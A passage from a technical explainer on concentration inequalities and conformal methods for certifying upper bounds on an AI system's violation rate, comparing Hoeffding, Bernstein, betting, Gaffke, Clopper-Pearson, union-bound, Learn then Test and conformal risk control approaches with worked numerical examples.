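The proof then spends half of the error probability on this statement and half on Bennett's inequality, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2/δ) in both. Substituting the first into the second gives

u = p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The 7/3 in the last term is 2 + 1/3. The 2 is added because the variance is unknown, and the 1/3 already appears in the bound for known variance.

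For the company, V is 0.00498. The two margins are 0.0061 and 0.0086, and the bound is 0.0197. About 0.0074 of the second margin comes from uncertainty about the variance. This part alone is larger than the observed rate, which makes the bound a poor choice for rare 0/1 violations.

The empirical Bernstein bound becomes useful when losses are graded, their variance is small and there are many trials. For 1,000 scores from the earlier grader, half of them 0.02 and half 0, it gives 0.0195, compared with 0.0198 for the Kullback-Leibler bound. With 10,000 scores split the same way, the two bounds are 0.0111 and 0.0126.

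### The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound

The binomial tail is within a constant factor of the worst case for graded losses too. *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004) shows that, for independent losses between 0 and 1, the tail probability of the sum is at most e ≈ 2.72 times that of a binomial count with the same mean. The losses may have different expected values, in which case the binomial's success probability p is their average. The proof replaces the exponential function of the Cramér-Chernoff method with functions that are zero up to a threshold and then grow like a power, which avoids much of the slack that the exponential adds for outcomes outside the tail.

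The inequality also holds for martingales. In that setting the constant must be at least 2, so it can be reduced by at most a factor of 1.36. According to Bentkus, finding the best constant for independent losses is very difficult.

Bates and colleagues combine this result with the Kullback-Leibler form by taking the smaller of the two ceilings:

P(p̂ ≤ t) ≤ min{exp(−n × D(t‖p)), e × P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ ⌈nt⌉)}.

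The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, so a total harm score of 5.1 counts as 6 violations. Inverting the second part gives the Clopper-Pearson bound with δ/e in place of δ. *C-SafeGen* uses it in this form for the graded output of a guardrail model.

With n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the Kullback-Leibler part gives the tighter bound after 0 or 1 violations, and the Bentkus part does after 2 or more. After 5 violations, for example, the Bentkus part gives an upper bound of 0.0121, compared with 0.0126 from the Kullback-Leibler part.

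For the grader's 1,000 scores, the combined bound is only slightly better, at 0.0189, because it too ignores how little the scores vary.

A tester can also turn graded losses into 0/1 losses by tossing a biased coin for each one, so that a score of 0.02 becomes a violation with probability 2%. The expected loss stays the same, so the exact bound applies. If the coins produce the expected 10 violations, the bound is 0.0169. But a second set of tosses could give a different bound, and a tester who keeps tossing until the bound looks good has no guarantee.

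### Betting bounds

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, take a different route. For each candidate rate m, the tester plays a game that starts with 1 unit of money. Before each trial, the tester picks a stake ν ≥ 0, using only the results of earlier trials. A trial with loss X then multiplies the money by

1 + ν(m − X).

The tester bets that the policy's violation rate is below m. If the true rate is m, each bet multiplies the tester's money by a factor with an expected value of 1, whatever the stake, so the money is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence, money that starts at 1 unit has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. At δ = 5%, a tester who turns 1 unit into 20 can rule out m. The upper bound is the smallest m that can be ruled out this way.

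With m = 1.26% and a constant stake of 0.61, each harmless answer increases the tester's money by 0.77%, and each violation reduces it by about 60%. After 995 harmless answers and 5 violations, the tester has about 20 units, just enough to rule out 1.26%. This stake is the best constant stake for that record, and it reproduces the Kullback-Leibler bound. In practice, the tester has to choose stakes without seeing the full record.

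Hoeffding's inequality also corresponds to a game, with the factor exp(ν(m − X) − ν²/8). If m is the true rate, its expected value is at most 1 and usually less, so the odds are against the tester. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's game is fair, which removes that source of slack.

A good stake is roughly √(2 ln(1/δ)/(nσ̂²)), where σ̂² is a running estimate of the variance. The tester bets more when the losses vary less, so the bound adapts to the variance without a separate correction for estimation error. The bound remains valid even if the estimate is bad, though it will be looser.

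The stake also needs a cap to keep the money from becoming negative, and the choice of cap matters a lot when violations are rare. Bates and colleagues cap the stake at 1. At that stake, a single violation multiplies the money by m, which removes about 98% of it when m is 2%. If the company's 5 violations are spread evenly through the test, this cap gives a bound of about 0.022. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest a cap of half or three quarters of the largest stake that can't make the money negative. With half, the bound is about 0.013.

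For the grader's scores, the higher cap gives the better bound, about 0.013 compared with 0.016 for the lower cap. The 0.013 bound would be hard to improve on, because a policy that produced the same scores but also had a 0.3% chance of a loss of 1 would have an expected loss of about 0.013, and 5% of its 1,000-trial tests would show none of those large losses.

In simulations with a range of graded losses, Bates and colleagues found the betting bound tighter than Hoeffding, Hoeffding-Bentkus and empirical Bernstein in every case. They recommend it for all graded losses and the exact binomial bound for 0/1 losses. However, the betting bound depends on the order of the trials, so two laboratories with the same scores in a different order may report different bounds. For independent trials, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest averaging the bettor's capital over many random orders.

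Gaffke's bound avoids this problem. It adds one imaginary loss of 1 to the sample and gives all n + 1 losses random weights that sum to 1. The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of the weighted average. According to *Exact, narrow and fast*, Vlassis and Thomas showed that the bound covers the true mean with the stated probability at every sample size. For 0/1 losses, the bound is the same as Clopper and Pearson's, as *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) also shows. "Inadmissible" means that some other valid interval is never wider and sometimes narrower.

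Researchers are still looking for better intervals. *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* (2026) gives an interval with an explicit formula, but Gaffke's interval always lies inside it. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) calls Gaffke's interval the previous empirical state of the art and proposes new betting stakes to try to match the normal approximation in large samples while keeping the finite-sample guarantee.

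### The bounds compared

The table gives one-sided upper bounds at δ = 5%. The second column is for the company's test, and the third is for the grader's sample, which has 500 scores of 0.02 and 500 of 0. The betting rows are calculated assuming that the violations in the test and the scores of 0.02 in the sample are spread evenly throughout.

| Method | 5 violations in 1,000 | Graded scores, average 0.01 |
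|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.0437 | 0.0487 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0197 | 0.0195 |
| Kullback-Leibler form | 0.0126 | 0.0198 |
| Hoeffding-Bentkus | 0.0121 | 0.0189 |
| Betting, stake capped at 1 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| Betting, stake capped at half the maximum | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| Gaffke | 0.0105 | 0.0130 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.0105 | does not apply |

The company's choice of method changes its published upper bound by a factor of four, even with the same data and error probability. A reader who sees only "at most 4.4% with 95% confidence" cannot tell whether the bound is high because the policy did badly or because the statistician used a loose inequality.

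### A record with no violations

After n trials without a violation, the exact equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so

u = 1 − δ^(1/n).

Since 1 − exp(−x) is slightly less than x for small x, u is slightly less than ln(1/δ)/n. At δ = 5% this is 2.996/n, which gives the rule of three: after n trials with no violations, the true rate is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. For n = 1,000 the exact bound is 0.002991 and the rule gives 0.003. The rule is conservative because its value is always larger than the exact bound. At δ = 1% the 3 becomes 4.6, and at δ = 0.1% it becomes 6.9, so a much smaller error probability raises the bound relatively little.

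The Kullback-Leibler form gives the same answer as the exact bound here. A betting game also gives this answer if the tester stakes the largest allowed amount, 1/(1 − m), on every trial. Each harmless answer then multiplies the tester's money by 1/(1 − m), and a single violation would lose all of it. The empirical Bernstein bound is about 8.6/n, because its last term remains when the sample variance is zero.

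Turning the formula around gives the number of clean trials that a claim requires:

n = ln(1/δ)/(−ln(1 − p)) ≈ 3/p at δ = 5%.

| Rate to certify | Exact | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 862 | 14,979 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8,609 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 86,075 | 150 million |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 8.6 million | 1.5 trillion |

Lowering the target violation rate p by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many trials with the exact method and a hundred times as many with Hoeffding's inequality. Under the exact method, a test with no violations rules out a rate of p at 95% confidence after about 3/p trials, the number in which a policy with that rate would be expected to commit three violations. Hoeffding's margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) even when no violations occur, so pushing it below p takes a number of trials proportional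 to 1/p².

### Planning for violations

A test plan that allows no violations needs the fewest trials, but even a good policy may fail it. To certify a violation rate of at most 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 clean trials. A policy with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the target, has only a 22% chance of passing. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the target.

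The alternative is a longer test that permits some violations. Certifying a violation rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials if one violation is allowed and about 105,000 if five are. A policy with half the target rate has a 90% chance of passing if the tester plans about 255,000 trials and accepts up to 17 violations. The tester has to fix both numbers in advance, because extending a test in response to a violation changes the error probability.

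Published rules of thumb for sample size can be far too optimistic for rare 0/1 violations. Bates and colleagues consider a sample large enough when the upper bound is within 10% of the true risk, and estimate from their simulations that about 10,000 points suffice for a risk of 0.1%. This may hold for graded losses with little variance. For 0/1 losses, 10,000 trials at p = 0.1% produce about 10 violations. With 10 violations, the exact bound at their error probability of 10% is 0.154%, more than 50% above the true risk. Getting within 10% takes about 190 violations, or 190,000 trials.

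### One-sided and two-sided bounds

A safety claim usually needs only an upper bound, so the tester can assign all of δ to the lower tail of the count. A two-sided interval also gives a lower bound on p, which is useful for showing that a policy is dangerous. Nazeri and colleagues compute two-sided intervals with half of the error probability on each side. If n trials produce no violations, their upper limit is 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n). At δ = 5% this is about 3.7/n, compared with 3/n for the one-sided bound, so certifying the same rate takes 23% more trials.

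For 5 violations in 1,000, the two-sided 95% interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, while the one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.05%. The interval's upper end, 1.16%, is also a valid one-sided bound, but at 97.5% confidence. Upper bounds from two safety reports are therefore directly comparable only if both reports use the same convention.

Two-sided intervals can be improved in ways that one-sided bounds cannot. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) lists two refinements that keep the guarantee. The Blyth-Still-Casella interval is shorter because it divides δ unevenly between the tails. Blaker's method also often gives a shorter interval than Clopper and Pearson's, but it occasionally produces two separate intervals.

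The tester has to choose between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval before seeing the data. Suppose a laboratory plans a two-sided 95% interval but switches to the one-sided bound whenever the test is clean, since a lower limit of zero seems to waste half of δ. If the policy's true rate is just above 3/n, almost 5% of tests are clean, and the one-sided bound is then below the true rate. Another 1.2% of tests have 8 or more violations, and the two-sided interval then lies entirely above the true rate. The total error rate is about 6%, which exceeds the 5% allowed at 95% confidence.

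## Bounds for policies chosen with the same data

The bounds so far apply to a policy fixed before the test. Developers often test several candidates, such as different fine-tuned versions of a model or different settings of a safety filter, and release the one with the fewest violations. The chosen policy's observed violation rate tends to be lower than its true rate, because it was selected partly for results that were due to chance.

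Suppose 100 candidates all have a true rate of 0.3%, and the company runs each of them on a separate set of 1,000 prompts. Each candidate has a 5% chance of a clean test, but the chance of at least one clean test among the 100 is 99.4%. The company releases a candidate with a clean test and reports the usual bound, 0.299%, which is too low. A bound with a nominal error probability of 5% is therefore wrong almost every time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives 1 − (1 − δ)^N as the probability of at least one error in N independent tests, each with error probability δ.

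### The union bound

The simplest correction uses the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Let Aⱼ be the event that the reported bound for candidate j is below its true rate. With M candidates,

P(A₁ or … or A_M) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(A_M).

If the company computes each bound with error probability δ/M instead of δ, the right-hand side is at most δ. All M bounds then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the selected policy's bound holds with at least that probability, however the company selected the policy.

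In the formulas, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(M/δ). After n trials without a violation, the exact bound is

u = 1 − (δ/M)^(1/n) ≈ ln(M/δ)/n.

For 1,000 clean trials and δ = 5%, this bound is 0.0030 for one policy, 0.0076 for the best of 100 and 0.0167 for the best of a million. The union bound doesn't require the candidates' results to be independent, so the company can test them all on the same 1,000 prompts. But M must count every candidate that could have been selected, including any the company later dropped from its report.

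The company can divide δ unequally, as long as it fixes the shares before the test. If it expects one candidate to win, it can give that candidate half of δ and divide the rest equally among the other 99. After a clean test, the bound is then 0.0037 for the favourite and 0.0083 for any other candidate.

Because M appears only inside a logarithm, the correction is modest for any list a person could write down, but it is too large to be useful for the set of all models that training might have produced. A model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^(128 billion) possible versions, and ln M is about 89 billion. Certifying a rate of 1% for whichever version training selects would take about 9 trillion clean trials. A filter whose threshold can be any real number has infinitely many versions, so the union bound gives no guarantee, even though thresholds that are very close together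 treat almost every answer alike.

### The largest gap over a class of policies

To handle infinitely many candidates, the tester can study the worst error over the whole class Π of policies at once:

Z = sup over π in Π of [p(π) − p̂(π)],

where p(π) and p̂(π) are the true and empirical violation rates of policy π, and "sup" means the largest value, or the limit of the largest values if no single policy reaches it. If Z is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, then every policy in the class has a true rate of at most its empirical rate plus ε. That includes the policy the company chose after looking at the data.

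Boucheron and colleagues return to quantities like Z throughout their book and describe them as one of the main reasons the theory developed. Bounding Z requires showing that it rarely exceeds its expected value by much and bounding that expected value.

A trial here consists of a prompt and the random numbers the sampler will use, which together determine the loss of every policy in the class. Z is thus a function of n independent trials, but it is not a sum, so the product rule behind Hoeffding's inequality does not apply.

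### The Efron-Stein inequality

The Efron-Stein inequality bounds the variance of any function of independent variables. Let Zᵢ′ be the value that Z would take if the tester replaced trial i with a fresh, independent one and kept the others. Then

Var(Z) ≤ ½ Σ E[(Z − Zᵢ′)²].

To prove this, suppose the trials are revealed one at a time, and let Δᵢ be the change in the expected value of Z when trial i is revealed. These changes are uncorrelated, so Var(Z) = ΣE[Δᵢ²]. Because the trials are independent, Δᵢ is the average, over the trials still hidden, of the difference between Z and its mean when only trial i varies. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so E[Δᵢ²] is at most the expected variance of Z when only trial i varies. That variance is half the expected squared difference between two values of Z computed with independent draws of trial i, which gives the formula.

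For a sum of independent variables the two sides are equal, so no smaller constant would work in general. Efron and Stein were studying the jackknife, which estimates the variance of a statistic by leaving out one observation at a time. Their inequality shows that the jackknife overestimates the variance on average.

Replacing one trial changes each policy's empirical rate by at most 1/n, so it changes Z by at most 1/n. More generally, if replacing trial i can change Z by at most cᵢ, the Efron-Stein inequality implies Var(Z) ≤ ¼Σcᵢ². Here each cᵢ is 1/n, so the bound is 1/(4n). With 1,000 trials, the standard deviation of Z from test to test is therefore at most 1.6 percentage points. This limit holds whether the class contains two policies or every possible setting of a neural network, although a richer class has a larger expected gap.

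### McDiarmid's inequality by the entropy method

With Chebyshev's inequality, the variance bound shows that Z exceeds its expected value by more than 7.1 points in at most 5% of tests. McDiarmid's inequality, also called the bounded differences inequality, is much tighter:

P(Z ≥ E[Z] + t) ≤ exp(−2t²/Σcᵢ²).

With cᵢ = 1/n, the right-hand side is exp(−2nt²), the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for a single policy. The 7.1 points shrink to 3.9.

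McDiarmid's proof used martingales. Boucheron and colleagues prefer the entropy method, which reaches the same inequality and extends to cases where bounded differences are not enough. The entropy of a positive random variable Y is

Ent(Y) = E[Y ln Y] − E[Y] ln E[Y].

Like the variance, it is never negative, and it is zero when Y is constant.

**Sub-additivity.** Let Entᵢ(Y) be the entropy of Y when only trial i varies and the others stay fixed. For independent trials,

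Ent(Y) ≤ Σ E[Entᵢ(Y)].

This has the same form as the Efron-Stein inequality, with entropy in place of variance. Like the product rule for sums, it reduces a problem about n trials to n problems about one trial each.

**A logarithmic Sobolev inequality.** Now set Y = exp(λZ). When only trial i varies, Z stays within an interval of length cᵢ, and the bound on ψ″ behind Hoeffding's lemma gives Entᵢ(exp(λZ)) ≤ (λ²cᵢ²/8) Eᵢ[exp(λZ)], where Eᵢ averages over trial i only. Summing over the trials,

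Ent(exp(λZ)) ≤ (λ²v/2) E[exp(λZ)], where v = ¼Σcᵢ².

Logarithmic Sobolev inequalities bound the entropy of a function by how strongly the function responds to changes in its inputs. The classical ones cover only normal variables and coin flips. Boucheron and colleagues therefore prove a modified version for independent variables of any kind:

Ent(exp(λZ)) ≤ Σ E[exp(λZ) × φ(−λ(Z − Zᵢ))], where φ(x) = exp(x) − x − 1.

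Here Zᵢ can be any quantity computed without trial i, such as the largest gap over the other n − 1 trials.

**Herbst's argument.** Let ψ(λ) be the logarithm of E[exp(λ(Z − E[Z]))]. A direct calculation shows that Ent(exp(λZ))/E[exp(λZ)] = λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ), so under bounded differences

λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ) ≤ λ²v/2.

Dividing by λ² makes the left-hand side the derivative of ψ(λ)/λ. That ratio tends to zero as λ does, so integrating from zero gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²v/2. This is the sub-Gaussian condition with variance factor v, and applying the Cramér-Chernoff method to it gives McDiarmid's inequality.

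The extra generality matters because McDiarmid's inequality uses only the worst possible change from each trial. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities Using the Entropy Method*, call it too rigid in many situations because it ignores the variance. The modified inequality needs a limit only on the sum of the squared changes. For example, the largest eigenvalue of a random symmetric matrix with independent entries between −1 and 1 exceeds its expected value by t with probability at most exp(−t²/32), whatever the size of the matrix. The sum of the squared changes never exceeds 16 in this case, but the individual changes are hard to limit, so McDiarmid's inequality gives no useful result.

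### Bousquet's inequality

Bousquet's inequality brings the variance into the bound on the largest gap. It assumes i.i.d. trials. Let σ² be the largest variance of a single loss over all policies in the class. With L = ln(1/δ), the inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Z ≤ E[Z] + √(2(σ² + 2E[Z])L/n) + L/(3n).

For a single policy, E[Z] is zero and the result is the bound that follows from Bennett's inequality. A class of policies therefore adds only the expected gap, E[Z], to the bound and 2E[Z] to the variance term. The proof starts from the modified logarithmic Sobolev inequality and uses the fact that the individual trials' contributions to the largest gap sum to at most that gap.

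Suppose every policy in a class has a true rate of at most 1%, the largest gap, Z, has an expected value of 0.05 percentage points, and the test has 100,000 trials. At δ = 5%, Z exceeds its expected value by at most 0.39 percentage points under McDiarmid's inequality and at most 0.08 points under Bousquet's.

A tester rarely knows in advance that every policy in the class is this safe. Theorists therefore divide the class into layers with similar variance and bound each layer separately. Boucheron and colleagues use this approach for classifiers chosen by their error on the sample. When the labels contain little noise, the excess error of the chosen classifier shrinks roughly like 1/n instead of 1/√n. But their theorem assumes that the best possible classifier belongs to the class, which they call "perhaps unrealistic". It also contains an unspecified constant, so it cannot be used to calculate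 a figure for a safety report.

### Symmetrization and Rademacher averages

The expected gap E[Z] depends on the unknown true rates. Symmetrization replaces it with something the tester can compute from the data.

Imagine a second test with n fresh trials. The true rate of a policy is the expected value of its rate in this second test, so E[Z] is at most the expected largest difference between the two tests' empirical rates. Swapping trial i of one test with trial i of the other changes nothing in distribution, so the tester can decide each swap by a fair coin. Each difference then gets a random sign εᵢ, equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Separating the two tests again gives

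E[Z] ≤ 2E[R], where R = (1/n) E_ε[sup over π of Σ εᵢℓᵢ(π)].

Here ℓᵢ(π) is the loss of policy π on trial i, and E_ε averages over the signs with the test data held fixed. R is the conditional Rademacher average of the class. It measures how well policies in the class can match random noise by committing violations on trials with a plus sign and avoiding them on trials with a minus sign.

Replacing one trial changes R by at most 1/n, so it changes Z − 2R by at most 3/n. McDiarmid's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the class satisfies

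p ≤ p̂ + 2R + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Suppose a filter gives each answer a harm score between 0 and 1 and withholds answers that score above a threshold, and the unfiltered model commits 100 violations in 1,000 trials. If we sort those 100 answers from lowest to highest score, any threshold lets through the answers up to some point and withholds the rest. The largest signed sum is therefore the highest point of a random walk with 100 steps, which is 7.5 on average, so R is 7.5/1,000 = 0.0075. The margin above the empirical rate is 0.015 + 0.116 = 0.131. Choosing among infinitely many thresholds adds only 1.5 percentage points. The other 11.6 come from applying an inequality that ignores variance to a small sample, and they make the bound useless because they exceed the unfiltered model's empirical rate of 10%.

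For large models, the Rademacher average R can be so large that the bound is uninformative. If developers could fine-tune a model to violate on exactly any chosen subset of the test prompts, the class would match every pattern of signs, so R would be one half and the bound would exceed 100%.

### The held-out set

Developers can avoid these problems by testing the final policy on data not used to train or choose it. Because the policy is fixed before the held-out trials begin, the bounds for a single policy apply, with ln(1/δ) and no term for the size of the class. A held-out test of 1,000 trials with no failures gives a bound of 0.30%, whether the policy is a one-threshold filter or a model with 8 billion parameters. Seldonian algorithms build a held-out safety test into training.

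The drawback is that the held-out trials cannot help to choose the policy. Suppose the company has 100 candidates and 1,000 prompts. If it runs every candidate on every prompt and the winner never fails, the bound on the winner's failure rate is 0.76%. If it chooses the winner on 500 prompts and tests only that candidate on the other 500, a second test with no failures gives a bound of 0.60% and the company needs 50,500 runs instead of 100,000. With an even split and no failures, a held-out set gives the smaller bound whenever there are more than 1/δ candidates, which is 20 at δ = 5%. However, choosing on half the prompts makes the company more likely to pick a worse candidate, which may then fail the second test.

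A held-out set is valid for one use. If a policy fails and the developer changes it and tests it again on the same prompts, the new policy depends on the held-out data through the earlier result. The more the developer learned from that result, the weaker the bound becomes.

Suppose the company allows itself 20 attempts, learns only whether each one passed, and stops at the first pass. Its second candidate is the one it would build after one failure, its third the one it would build after two, and so on. The test data determine only how far down this list of 20 the company goes, so a union bound over the list applies and gives 0.60% after a clean test. If the company instead learns the number of violations each time, every attempt has 1,001 possible results. There could then be 1,001^19 different twentieth candidates, and the union bound gives 12.6%. This is a worst case, since few developers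 would react differently to every possible count, but the company cannot claim a lower figure without a further argument.

The damage is greatest when developers see the prompts that failed. They could train the model to refuse those 5 prompts and change nothing else. The retest would then show no failures, although the true failure rate would be almost the same as before. At that point the company needs new held-out data.

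### Learn then Test

Tuning a filter on held-out data also reuses the data, but in a limited way, because the company can list the settings in advance. *Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, treats the choice as a multiple-testing problem. The company computes a p-value for each setting against the chosen limit, as it did for a single policy. It then certifies settings using a procedure that keeps the probability of any false certification at or below δ.

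The Bonferroni correction, which again uses the union bound, certifies a setting if its p-value is at most δ/N, where N is the number of settings. With 100 settings, 1,000 trials and a limit of 1%, a setting can have at most one violation to be certified.

Fixed-sequence testing is less strict because it tests each setting at the full δ, so a setting can now have up to 4 violations and still pass. The company orders the settings before it sees the data, usually from strictest to most lenient, tests them in that order, and stops at the first one that fails. This needs no correction because the company can only make a false certification if it certifies the first setting in the order whose true rate exceeds the limit, and the probability of that is at most δ. A badly chosen order may stop the procedure early, but it does not affect the guarantee.

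The guarantee holds for all certified settings at once, so the company can use the same data to choose one of them, such as the one that withholds the fewest answers. The test may certify no setting.

The choice of p-value still matters. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) presents the procedure with a p-value from Hoeffding's inequality and mentions the Hoeffding-Bentkus version as an alternative. With 1,000 trials and a limit of 1%, only the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value could ever certify a setting.

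*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed-sequence testing to medical summaries written by a language model. Its system shows a clinician the source sentences that look important and seem to be missing from the summary. It has one threshold for importance and one for missing content, each with 21 levels, for 441 combinations. The aim is to leave at most 15% of true omissions unshown, averaged over documents, with 95% confidence. The tests run from the combinations that show the most text to those that show the least, and the system uses the certified combination with the least text to review.

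Fixed-sequence testing makes certification possible with as few as 19 calibration documents, while the Bonferroni correction over 441 combinations would need at least 56. Bedi and colleagues also warn against calibrating one threshold and then adding an uncalibrated one, because the extra condition can hide omissions that the calibrated threshold would have shown.

Learn then Test does not require the risk to fall steadily as a setting becomes stricter. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses it for this reason. The method lets a language model answer from an intermediate layer once its confidence passes a threshold, because misleading context does most of its harm in the later layers. The loss compares this answer with the same model's answer without context, so it ranges from −1, when context helps, to 1,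 when it hurts.

Earlier work set negative losses to zero, which hides the benefit of good context and leads to overly cautious thresholds. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale the loss and the limit to lie between 0 and 1. A limit of 0.05 becomes 0.525, and a policy that does as well as the model without context has a rescaled mean of 0.5. Rescaling preserves the benefit of good context, but it moves the test close to 0.5, where tail bounds are weakest. If that policy's empirical mean were also 0.5, certifying it with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 2,400 trials.

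### Guarantees on average

Learn then Test ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the true rate of the selected setting is at most the limit r. Conformal risk control also selects a setting from calibration data, but it guarantees only that the expected loss on the next trial is at most r (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Conformal Risk Control*, 2022). As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, this expectation is over both the calibration data and the new trial. The true rate can therefore exceed r for some calibration datasets if it is low enough for others.

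Let λ measure how strict a filter is, and let B be the largest possible loss. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

(total loss on the n calibration trials + B)/(n + 1) ≤ r.

The rule in effect counts the next trial's loss as B, the worst case. If the company could also see that trial's actual loss, it could choose the most lenient setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 trials was at most r. If the trials are exchangeable, the next trial is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is at most r. Because the rule uses B instead of the actual loss, it always chooses a setting at least as strict. If a stricter setting never increases the loss, the expected loss under the rule is also at most r.

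The proof uses no concentration inequality and has no δ. It needs exchangeable trials, a bounded loss that never increases as the setting gets stricter, and a strictest setting that always meets the limit. The underlying model must also stay fixed during calibration, as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) notes. That paper gives a way to improve any valid rule of this kind while keeping the guarantee, but in many cases there is little room for improvement. For i.i.d. trials and non-negative losses that vary smoothly enough, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the standard rule's expected loss is at least r − 2B/(n + 1).

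For a filter with 100 settings, 1,000 calibration trials, a limit of 1% and δ = 5%, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Most violations allowed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Learn then Test, Bonferroni | 1 | true rate at most 1%, with 95% confidence |
| Learn then Test, fixed sequence | 4 | true rate at most 1%, with 95% confidence |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | violation rate at most 1% on average over calibrations |

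If the filter's threshold can vary continuously and the unfiltered rate is well above 1%, conformal risk control selects a setting with a true rate above 1% in about 46% of calibrations, even though the average is just under 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps. They set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The measured risk averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the measured risks were roughly normally distributed, about 45% were above the limit, although some of the spread comes from measuring the risk on only 781 images.

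Neither guarantee implies the other at the same level. If the average rate is at most 1%, Markov's inequality shows only that the true rate reaches 20% in at most 5% of calibrations. A rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence allows an average of nearly 6%, because the rate could be 100% in the other 5% of calibrations. A company that recalibrates thousands of separate filters and cares about total harm can reasonably rely on the average guarantee, but a regulator who approves one system on the basis of one calibration needs the high-probability guarantee.

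Bedi and colleagues use conformal risk control and Learn then Test in the same system. For unsupported statements in a summary, they use conformal risk control to keep the chance that a document contains an unflagged unsupported statement at or below 15% on average. Over 100 random splits of each of five datasets, the mean rates were 5.7% to 12.8%. For omissions, where they used Learn then Test, the mean rates were 2.0% to 10.4%. They attribute the larger safety margin for omissions to Learn then Test's stronger guarantee. That is plausible, but the comparison is rough because the two losses measure different things.

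Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiRisk*, extend the average guarantee to a series of filters on a language model's output, such as one for unsafe answers and another for uncertain ones. They criticize Learn then Test as overly conservative because it corrects for multiple testing. In the table, that correction appears to explain only part of the conservatism. Changing from Bonferroni to a fixed sequence removes the correction and raises the number of allowed violations from 1 to 4, and accepting a weaker guarantee raises it from 4 to 9.

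Conformal risk control can fail completely when a stricter setting sometimes increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an example in which the expected loss is as close as they like to the maximum possible loss, B, whatever limit was set on it. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any stricter one, but this is far too cautious unless the original loss is nearly monotone.

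*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof of conformal risk control into two steps. A monotone loss makes the selection rule stable, meaning roughly that one more trial would not change the result for the worse, and stability controls the risk. Other stable rules can therefore have guarantees too. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves finite-sample guarantees when the calibration set is large enough relative to the number of settings. Wynn and colleagues call Learn then Test "the only viable option" for their non-monotone loss. That claim is too strong if an average guarantee is enough, but multiple testing is still the natural choice for a high-probability guarantee with such a loss.

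## Dependent samples, early stopping and unbounded losses

The bounds for a single policy assume that the trials are independent, that the tester fixed their number in advance, and that the loss has a known upper limit. Real tests often break at least one of these assumptions. The standard theory offers little help with dependent trials. Boucheron and colleagues say in their introduction that they "entirely avoid" functions of dependent variables, and they refer readers to separate work on Markov chains, Markov random fields and mixing processes, in which dependence fades with time.

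### Repeated prompts

Suppose 1,000 clean trials are really 100 randomly drawn prompts, each run ten times with identical outcomes. The exact bound on the failure rate at δ = 5% is then 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.030, ten times the 0.003 for n = 1,000. If the true failure rate is just above 0.003, all 100 prompts come out clean 74% of the time, so a tester who uses n = 1,000 reports a bound below the true rate in 74% of tests.

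Dependence is usually weaker than this. Let m be the number of trials in a group, σ² the variance of one loss and ρ the correlation between two losses in the same group. The variance of a group's total contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², so it is mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ

is the design effect. Survey statisticians divide n by it to get an effective sample size. For 1,000 trials in groups of ten, the effective size is 526 at ρ = 0.1, 182 at ρ = 0.5 and 100 at ρ = 1.

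The design effect corrects a variance but does not prove a tail bound. The tester has to know ρ, which a clean test cannot estimate because its losses do not vary. Even the right value of ρ can give a wrong bound. For example, suppose a software setting makes the model refuse every request on one day in ten, and 1% of its answers are violations on all other days, so that p averages 0.9%. If the company runs all 1,000 trials on one randomly chosen day, they form a single group. The correlation between two trials is 0.001, the design effect is 2.0 and the effective sample size is about 500. After a clean test, the exact formula with n = 500 gives an upper bound of 0.6%, which is below the true p. One test in ten falls on a day when the model refuses everything and is therefore clean, so the bound is wrong at least 10% of the time. Running ten times as many trials on the same day would not help.

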